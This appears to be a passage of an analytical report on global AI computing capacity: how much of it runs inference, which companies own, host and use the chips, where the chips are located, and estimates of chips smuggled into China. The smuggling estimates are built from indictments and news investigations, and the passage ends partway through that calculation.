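Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers process a total of about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI cited this estimate in May 2026 alongside Google's statement that it served 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms. Google's number very likely includes tokens in users' prompts as well as in the answers, and the calculation below assumes the world total does too.

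Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens a second, or about 5,600 for each of its 72 GPUs, when prompts have 8,000 tokens and answers have 1,000. The estimate includes the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This speeds up decoding about threefold and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

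The 400,000 figure is modelled from benchmark runs that all used far fewer chips than a full rack, so actual racks may deliver less.

At this rate, the GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025, which amount to about 8.6 million H100e, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. Five billion tokens a second, with eight prompt tokens for each output token, includes 560 million output tokens a second. Producing them would take 2.8% of these systems' capacity, or about 240,000 H100e. The requirement rises to 280,000 H100e with prompts of 25,000 tokens and 670,000 with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

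Real services need many more chips than that, for reasons that are easy to name and hard to quantify:

- **Bigger models.** GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges about twice its costs and that Kimi's price is close to cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token about 3.75 times as expensive to produce. Many other tokens come from models smaller than Kimi.
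- **Older chips.** Hopper systems produce fewer tokens per H100e than Blackwell, especially for coding agents.
- **Uneven demand.** A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Anthropic has cut quotas at peak times and offered incentives for use at quiet ones, which suggests that the difference is large.

The table combines these into three cases. The first row is from Epoch AI, apart from the conversion to H100e. The highest value in the model-cost row is Epoch AI's guess, and the remaining factors are assumptions.

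| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e needed on fully loaded Blackwells serving Kimi K2.6 (prompt length) | 0.24 million (8,000) | 0.28 million (25,000) | 0.67 million (128,000) |
| Cost of the average token, relative to Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Tokens per H100e, relative to Blackwell | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average load | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| H100e needed | 0.3 million | 2.2 million | 17 million |
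| Share of 20 million H100e running | 1.5% | 11% | 83% |

The 20 million figure is the number running at the end of March 2026, assuming that the deployment lag was one quarter and that Exponential View's estimate describes the first quarter of 2026. A range from 1.5% to 83% is nearly useless, but the high case can be ruled out. In that case, Google alone would need about 4 million H100e to serve its 1.2 billion tokens a second. It owned about 5 million at the end of 2025, and its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to the cloud business, which rents much of it to outside customers. The 128,000-token prompts typical of long coding sessions also can't describe Google's traffic, much of which consists of short search summaries. In a sample of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the average prompt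 had about 6,000 tokens.

We can also check the middle case against Google's numbers. If DeepMind had about 0.6 million H100e left for inference after research, and those chips served Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second, the world's 5 billion tokens a second would need about 2.5 million. SemiAnalysis's higher figure for DeepMind's training would leave only about 0.2 million for inference, and the world would need 0.9 million. Both results are probably somewhat low, because the token count is a few months newer than the chip count and Google added chips in between. They are still much closer to the middle case than to either extreme.

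The middle case has one bias in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's model treats every request as new, but in a long conversation the chip can reuse stored results for most of the prompt, which would reduce the number of chips needed. When Epoch AI priced the work of coding agents, it assumed that 80% of prompt tokens came from this cache.

Serving language models therefore seems to have occupied about a tenth of the running chips in early 2026. The group estimate is comparable, with inference by the five developers and Microsoft adding up to 2.8 million H100e, or 18% of the chips running at the end of 2025. If 2 to 3 million H100e can serve nearly all the world's commercial tokens, the 7.9 million held by everyone else can't be doing much of that work. Half of them could be running inference only if they ran recommenders, image and video models, or private models whose tokens no provider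 counts. So the token count gives reason to suspect the world share is in the lower half of the 34% to 70% range.

The share could rise quickly. Google's token count and Exponential View's total both grew about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce grows 3.4-fold a year. If both trends continued and models stayed the same size, the share of chips serving tokens would almost triple every year, from 11% in early 2026 to about a third in early 2027. Anthropic's accounts give reason to doubt this extrapolation, because cheaper inference and higher prices per unit of computing let its revenue grow six times as fast as its serving costs.

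### What to count as inference

Running a recommender counts as inference under the plain definition, because a trained model takes in what someone has watched and clicked and scores each item it could show next. But a government worried about advanced AI may not care about chips that rank videos.

Little is known about how many chips run recommenders. Analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders took 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, though Epoch AI describes the remarks as off-hand. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the computing power Meta added that year to the company's AI laboratory. Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of the spending is for AI and 51% is for the core business. Recommenders could then account for as little as 21% of all spending, or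 30% of the AI spending.

The share of a recommender's chips used for training is even less clear. Meta trains its recommendation models on "thousands" of GPUs, and the models make trillions of recommendations a day. Thousands of GPUs are a small part of 830,000 H100e, so most of the rest probably serve recommendations. But Meta also needs chips to test many versions of each model, and the 75% in the group estimate is a guess.

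Inference inside research is harder to classify. During reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts through ordinary inference, which is slow because memory bandwidth limits decode. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a first training run uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, though their appendix uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. At 25% and 10%, reinforcement learning would occupy the chips 2.5 times as long as a first training run with the same number of operations. A split by chip-hours therefore gives reinforcement learning far more weight than a split by operations.

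This matters little for the final training runs that produce released models, because they use a small part of R&D computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another.

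Producing synthetic data is inference by any technical definition, and so is the work of a company's own staff using coding agents. Anthropic's accounts put the staff's use of Claude under R&D. No developer publishes a breakdown of these uses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* offers a guess at how a leading company might divide its computing in 2027:

- 35% for research experiments
- 20% for synthetic data
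- 5% to 10% for running AI systems that do research
- about 20% each for training runs and for serving customers

By those proportions, synthetic data and AI researchers account for about a third of R&D computing. Experiments account for a bit more than two-fifths, and each experiment includes running a model to see how well it does.

OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving free users in 2025, nearly half of its inference spending. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI recorded some of this as marketing. If only paid use counted as inference, OpenAI's inference share for 2025 would drop from about half to 28%.

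The next table applies each choice to the middle estimate, in which 8 million of the 16 million H100e run inference. It applies AI 2027's proportions to the 3.7 million H100e that the five developers use for R&D, although those proportions are a forecast for a later year.

| Choice | Change in H100e | World share |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | | 50% |
| Leave out recommenders and similar uses at Google and Meta | −1.2 million | 43% |
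| Leave out free users of OpenAI and Anthropic | −0.5 million | 47% |
| Add synthetic data and AI systems that do research | +1.3 million | 58% |
| Add half of research experiments | +0.8 million | 55% |
| Add final training runs, as if all of it were generation | +0.4 million | 52% |

The narrowest combination gives 39% and the broadest 66%. Both understate the effect because the table reclassifies only the named companies' work. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, presumably runs large recommenders too, and smaller developers also generate synthetic data.

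### A range for later calculations

The central estimate is that 50% of installed capacity was running inference at the end of 2025. The range of 34% to 70% covers the uncertainty about chips outside the largest developers. Nearly all published estimates fall within this range, including Deloitte's for 2026, and so do the values under the different definitions in the table above. The range is a judgement about plausible values, not a 90% interval, because there are no data to calculate one.

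The evidence for 2026 doesn't justify changing the range. Inference took a growing share of OpenAI's computing up to 2025 and a shrinking share of Anthropic's up to mid-2026, and nobody has measured the chips that other users hold. Applying the range to the roughly 33 million H100e running at the end of September 2026 gives 11 million to 23 million H100e of inference, with a middle value of 16.5 million.

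## Which companies own, house and use the capacity in large data centres?

Chip makers rarely name their customers, so Epoch AI divides each maker's sales among the likely buyers to estimate who owned the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The owner is obvious when a company designs chips for its own use, but Nvidia has many buyers, so dividing its sales takes several steps.

### Dividing Nvidia's sales

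Nvidia sometimes tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers. It said "cloud service providers" accounted for about 45% in the quarter to July 2024, and "large cloud service providers" for about 50% in most quarters from then until July 2025. For the quarter to January 2026, it instead reported that "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant the top five companies, accounted for slightly over 50%.

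Epoch AI interprets "large cloud providers" as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" as those four plus Meta. If so, the largest buyers' share fell, because four companies accounted for half of the revenue in mid-2025 and five accounted for barely more than half at the end of the year. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia's percentages include chips bought through server makers, since direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

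Nvidia doesn't publish a share for each company, so Epoch AI uses estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and by the research firm Omdia.

| | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
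| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | not given | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming. Data centres made up about 88% of revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI divides by 0.88 to get shares of data-centre sales. Omdia's chip counts imply much lower total sales than Epoch AI's model does, so Epoch AI scales them to make the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue. Omdia's counts therefore help to show how the five compare with one another, but not how much they bought in total.

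Meta is one of the few companies whose own figures can be used to check estimates of chip purchases. In January 2024 it said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which is 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million that Nvidia sold. Meta never confirmed that it had met the plan.

The analysts' estimates stop at the start of 2025, so Epoch AI checks the later shares against capital spending. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, it would have spent about $22 billion on Nvidia equipment, or 31% of its $72 billion of capital spending. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's part of Meta's budget would have shrunk in that case, in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. A share of 13% gives $26 billion, or 36%. Microsoft's 21% comes to about $42 billion, or 38% of its $110 billion. Oracle's share implies about $15 billion of its $35 billion,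 or 43%. A higher percentage is plausible for Oracle because it leases its buildings and spends most of its capital on equipment.

Epoch AI also estimated the shares from capital spending, by working out how much of it could have gone to Nvidia. This gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the analysts' estimates, but they are two to three percentage points below the shares it uses. Using the lower shares would reduce the two companies' combined capacity by up to about 0.7 million H100e. Some of that capacity would have to be reassigned to the other three hyperscalers, because Nvidia's statements limit how low the combined share of all five can be.

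Those statements also leave room for error in the combined share. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 46% or 47%, a few percentage points below the "approximately 50%" that Nvidia reported for large cloud providers. Nvidia may have counted another company in that group, possibly CoreWeave, which holds about 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

The last step turns revenue into chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than two groups of neoclouds do, so they get more chips for each dollar. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the correction is:

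- chips relative to revenue share = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers have half the market and get a 10% discount, they received about 6% more chips than an estimate based on their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90). With a 5% discount, they received about 3% more.

### Chips from other makers

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because neither company was known to have delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025. It divides AMD's chips using Omdia's estimate that in 2024 Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips, AMD's main AI chip, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI has little confidence in those shares and puts Meta's 2025 share between 30% and 60%.

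One estimate of xAI's holdings is based on its data centres rather than Nvidia's sales. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. The first 110,000 GB200 GPUs at Colossus 2 add the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, for a total of about 554,000. The method leaves out chips that xAI had received but not yet switched on.

### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

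Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its breakdown of chips by owner is complete only through the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100e | 90% interval | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.2 million | not calculated | 16% |
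| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 12% |
| Amazon | about 2.2 million | not calculated | 11% |
| Oracle | about 1.1 million | not calculated | 5–6% |
| **Five hyperscalers** | **about 14.2 million** | not calculated | **71%** |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 million | not calculated | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81–0.87 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 0.55–0.71 million (running) | 3% |
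| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | not calculated | 17% |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough calculations from the shares above. Epoch AI's totals for Google and Meta imply that each percentage point of Nvidia's sales equals about 0.14 million H100e. Microsoft's 21% is therefore 2.9 million, and its AMD chips add about 0.3 million. Amazon has about 1.25 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 0.92 million of Trainium2. The estimates for the three companies add up to 6.5 million H100e, but the 71% total leaves 6.9 million for them. The calculation omits older Amazon chips, which may explain some of the gap.

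Google's lead comes from its own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

The intervals cover uncertainty about both how many chips the makers sold and who bought them. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Meta and Google both own more, and their shares of the total barely change. Overlapping intervals can therefore make the order of the companies look less certain than it is.

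Published shares also differ because Epoch AI has corrected its data. An earlier Epoch AI post estimated that the five hyperscalers held about two-thirds of the world's computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e would be 68% of a world total of 21 million but 71% of 20 million, so the error would explain most of the difference between the published shares.

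### What changed in 2026

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, splits data-centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October into $60.1 billion from "Hyperscale" and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and enterprises. Hyperscale customers therefore accounted for 56%. Revenue from the other group had grown by 195% in a year, against 110% for data centres as a whole. Working backwards, the other group's share was about 31% a year earlier and is now 44%.

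Nvidia's Hyperscale category probably includes more companies than the five hyperscalers. The growth rates imply that the category accounted for about 69% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025, but Nvidia said that its top five brought in slightly over 50% in the next quarter. Hyperscale's share is unlikely to have fallen that far in three months.

Even so, the 56% allows a rough update. Suppose Nvidia still supplied about 65% of all H100e sold, as at the end of 2025, and the five hyperscalers bought 56% of its chips. With Google's 2 million H100e of new TPUs, and Amazon's and AMD's shares unchanged, the hyperscalers would have acquired about 6.1 million of the 9 million H100e sold in the third quarter of 2026, or 68%. If they bought the same share all year, they owned about 69% of the chips sold by the end of September. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the 56% covers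 a wider category than the five hyperscalers.

Some of the TPUs may also belong to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, said that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of the newest version, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. They would amount to nearly 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. Not every TPU could then be counted as Google's. If Anthropic received 25% of its order in the third quarter, the hyperscalers' share of that quarter's sales would fall to about 64%.

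### The other neoclouds

CoreWeave is the only neocloud whose size outsiders can estimate closely. It has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 had less than 0.85 million H100e between them at the end of 2025. The better-known ones include Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe. Epoch AI says that the revenue of Lambda and Nebius is a small fraction of CoreWeave's, and that it is hard to find out how much computing power Crusoe owns outright.

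Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia computing power that it can't assign to an owner. This unassigned power is about 3.3 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total. Both claims can be true if much of it belongs to neoclouds outside the United States and Europe, or to many small ones. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" may account for a large part of it. Governments promote these projects to build up national AI capacity, but private companies, many of them neoclouds, usually own the hardware. Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from this category, which would be about 1 million H100e.

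All neoclouds, including CoreWeave, had an estimated 2.0 million to 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% to 17% of the world total. This estimate assumes that neoclouds own between a third and three-quarters of the 3.4 million H100e in the table's last row, a share that can't be checked against any disclosure. That row also includes smuggled chips and chips owned by companies that use them themselves, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025.

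Nvidia has helped neoclouds grow by investing directly in them, so that a few hyperscalers don't dominate its market. Hyperscalers are also among the neoclouds' main customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI was probably the next largest in that quarter, with 20%. If Microsoft's share of capacity matched its share of revenue, it was using about 0.35 million of CoreWeave's H100e in early 2026.

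When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips to its customers, the same GPU can appear in CoreWeave's fleet, in Microsoft's cloud and in a customer's computing budget.

### Hosts and landlords

Many chip owners rent space from colocation hosts and install their own computers there. Equinix and Digital Realty are long-established hosts with thousands of tenants, while other hosts build whole campuses for one AI customer. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, now houses computers for CoreWeave.

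Nobody appears to publish a total for the AI chips housed in other companies' data centres, but the chip owners' leases can be used to estimate a rough minimum. Oracle has said that it leases its land, buildings and power, so nearly all of its 1.1 million H100e should be in other companies' data centres. CoreWeave also relies mainly on rented buildings. Together the two have about 2 million H100e, or a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The real share must be larger, because Microsoft and Meta also lease data centres, but they don't disclose how much of their AI hardware is in them.

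The leased total will probably grow. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle signed leases for more than 2 GW in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, those sites could hold about 2 million H100e when finished, though a lease doesn't guarantee that the data centre will open.

Adding these chips to the owners' totals would count them twice, and OpenAI's campus in Abilene shows how. Epoch AI traces it as follows:

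- **Landlord.** Crusoe and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own the site, or at least part of it. Oracle starts paying its leases only when a landlord delivers a finished data centre with working utilities.
- **Chip owner.** Oracle buys the GPUs and runs them as part of its cloud. Epoch AI estimates that it bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about half went to Abilene.
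- **User.** OpenAI rents the computing power. It has no known stake in the site, even though the campus bears the name of its Stargate project.

With all eight buildings running, Abilene has about 1 million H100e. Crusoe and Blue Owl host this capacity, Oracle owns it and OpenAI uses it, so adding up separate lists of hosts, owners and users would count it three times.

The arrangement is the same when a neocloud takes Oracle's place. Core Scientific provides a building with power, CoreWeave fills it with its own GPUs, and a laboratory such as OpenAI rents them. Some companies have more than one role. Crusoe is a landlord at Abilene and a neocloud elsewhere. Fluidstack, another neocloud, is developing a data centre with Anthropic that appears to be meant for Anthropic's TPUs. Epoch AI describes its ownership structure as complicated.

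### Who uses the chips

The order changes when companies are ranked by use. Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, cover all the computing power each developer used for research, training and inference. The shares are based on an assumed deployment lag of one quarter, which means 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
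|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.1 million** | | **38%** |

OpenAI ranks first, though it owns almost none of the chips it uses. The estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity it disclosed, and Nvidia's accounts offer some support. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses for itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's total equals about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold. Epoch AI has since raised the estimate for SpaceXAI slightly, to 635,000 H100e,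 which doesn't affect the ranking.

The two laboratories inside larger companies are the hardest to estimate. Google's fleet had about 3.4 million H100e running. Since about half of Google's capacity serves the cloud business, Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part of each half separately:

- DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% of the cloud half + 0.5 × 57% of the internal half = 46%

The cloud half includes some DeepMind work, because Google sells Gemini models to businesses there. Epoch AI infers that serving these customers took less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic probably sold more to businesses and used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. The internal half also runs advertising, search, maps and other products, and Epoch AI says its 57% estimate involves a lot of guesswork.

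SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training took 40% of Google's computing power is hard to reconcile with these figures. If half went to the cloud business, only 10% would be left for Google's advertising and all its consumer products, including the Gemini chatbot. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the whole fleet at 32% to 67%.

Epoch AI assumes that Meta's laboratory used 52% of the 1.7 million H100e the company had running, and that recommender systems and other business used the rest. Epoch AI adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

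### Why the five probably used under half

The main reason is that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power but give their laboratories only about half of what they own. The estimate is also fairly robust to errors. If the errors are unrelated, a 90% interval for the sum of the five estimates extends up to roughly 7.5 million H100e, or 47% of the 16 million running.

If the deployment lag was two quarters, 12 million H100e were running and the five laboratories used about 5.6 million of them, or 47%. This estimate takes the low end of Epoch AI's range for how many of the chips owned by DeepMind's and Meta's parent companies were running. Epoch AI calculates the two laboratories' use from those chips, so a longer lag reduces their use as well as the total. Without that reduction, the five laboratories' use would be 6.1 million H100e, or 51%.

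These may not be the five largest users. Amazon and Microsoft have their own laboratories, and Epoch AI says it doesn't know much about their scale. If one of them used as much as Meta's laboratory, the six laboratories together would account for about 44% of the 16 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's AI computing power, and their share may rise quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started at 20% and their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. They could not keep up that pace for the full five years, because their growth would increasingly depend on how many chips the whole industry could make.

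### Models that clouds run for the laboratories

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which run the models on hardware they control. The table treats the two laboratories differently because it follows their accounts.

Anthropic pays for the computing power behind sales made through its cloud partners and records all of the revenue as its own, so its 1.19 million H100e include that capacity. The partners reportedly received $360 million in revenue shares for 2025, about half of the gross margin on the sales. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners' share was 20% to 40% of revenue, and total sales through them were $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these sales were roughly $1 billion and that serving those customers took about 10% of Anthropic's computing power, or about 120,000 H100e.

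OpenAI's total probably leaves out the capacity that Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models, which OpenAI didn't pay for. Adding 25%, Epoch AI's high estimate for this capacity, would bring OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e and the five laboratories to 41% of the world's running chips. The case for counting this capacity as OpenAI's has weakened since April 2026, when a renegotiation ended OpenAI's 20% share of the revenue from those models.

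### Capacity rented between rivals

Developers now rent from direct competitors. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic grew by about another 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Not counting any other capacity it added, these two additions bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI had six months earlier.

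SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. These are presumably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, so the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.70 implied by OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, so its willingness to pay this much suggests that chips already in operation had become scarce, though the fee may cover more than the GPUs. SpaceX also has a smaller deal, worth $150 million a month, with Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models.

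SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and Google's rental would reduce that to roughly 0.84 million. SpaceX would then be renting about 40% of the sites' computing power to two of its main rivals, not counting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI would still have more computing power than at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

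Meta also rents capacity from competitors. Epoch AI counts publicly reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year once fully running. At the roughly $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes Meta pays, that would provide about 640,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. Little of this capacity was in use by then. CoreWeave's accounts suggest that Meta was still spending at most $0.8 billion a year there in early 2026, on a contract worth $2.3 billion a year. Meta may also start selling some of its own capacity.

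## In which countries is the capacity, and how much is missing from the records?

A company's nationality is a poor guide to where its chips are. Oracle serves Chinese customers such as ByteDance, reportedly from data centres outside China, so a chip can belong to an American company, sit in a third country and run a Chinese company's models. Chip makers' sales records don't reliably show where chips are either. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them server assemblers, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from those customers was for end users in the United States and Europe, as Epoch AI notes.

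Lists of individual sites are better evidence, but the one in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers less than half of the world's AI computing power, by its own estimate. Customs records cover more of the chips but give only the country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an explorer, released in October 2026, that combines trade data with each country's own production. An estimated 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

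Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) owned about 78% of the H100e sold by the end of 2025. If the customs estimate covers roughly the same chips, at least 6% of the world's capacity, or 1.2 million H100e, belongs to American companies but is in other countries. An error of a few points in the 78% or in the customs estimate could erase that 6%, but counting the chips that other American companies own would raise it.

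### The supercomputer dataset

The most widely cited country shares come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues built from company announcements, existing rankings and automated web searches in English and Chinese. They count a system of AI chips on one campus as an AI supercomputer if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at that time. By March 2025 this threshold was about 2,000 H100e. The country comparison uses the 470 systems left after they removed planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases.

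| | Share of 16-bit performance, March 2025 | H100e in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | 850,000 |
| China | about 15% | 110,000 |
| European Union | about 5% | 50,000 |

China's share is 15% in one column but at most 11% (110,000 H100e) in the other, probably because of missing data. The dataset divides each system's best known performance by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a system with only a 16-bit figure counts for half of what it should. China's 16-bit total equals that of about 190,000 H100s, and half of that is 95,000, close to the published 110,000. The 15% is therefore the better guide to the dataset's contents.

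The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of global capacity, so it is hard to tell how well it represents the world. Pilz and colleagues compared its figure for China with an estimate by the market research firm IDC, which implies that the dataset included 20% of the country's 16-bit performance at the end of 2024. On that estimate, China's share of the world total was about 15% if the dataset also included 20% of global performance, but about 7% if it included only 10%.

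Some systems are also more likely to be missing than others. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do. The dataset includes 8,000 of ByteDance's reported 310,000 Hopper chips and none of Tencent's 230,000. China's share in the data rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether the rise was real.

Chinese operators also have reasons not to disclose their capacity. The US put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist after they publicised their machines, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) anonymises the Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures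 as lower bounds.

### Why one figure is 15% and another 5%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is a third of China's share in the supercomputer dataset, but the two numbers measure different things.

The 15% covers systems located in China, regardless of who owns them or how the owners got the chips. It comes from a small sample in which government machines are probably overrepresented, and it includes old systems and chips from minor Chinese makers. The 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies bought through official channels. It comes from sales data, so it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a cluster, but it leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

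The dates also matter, because the world's running capacity roughly tripled during 2025 while Nvidia's official sales to China stopped for much of the year. China's share therefore probably fell between March and December.

Official purchases in China total about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia chips sold officially there since 2022 is 400,000, and AMD adds about 20,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk that uses Epoch AI's shipment data, puts Huawei's chips at about 700,000.

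### Smuggled chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and the government restricted those a year later. In April 2025 it also required a licence to sell the H20 to China. Each restriction gave buyers in China more reason to get chips illegally.

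Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The diversion estimate begins with indictments and news investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power:

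- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors accuse employees of this American server maker of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million of it arrived. Epoch AI assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion did.
- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having done so.

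The calculation is then:

- smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that was detected

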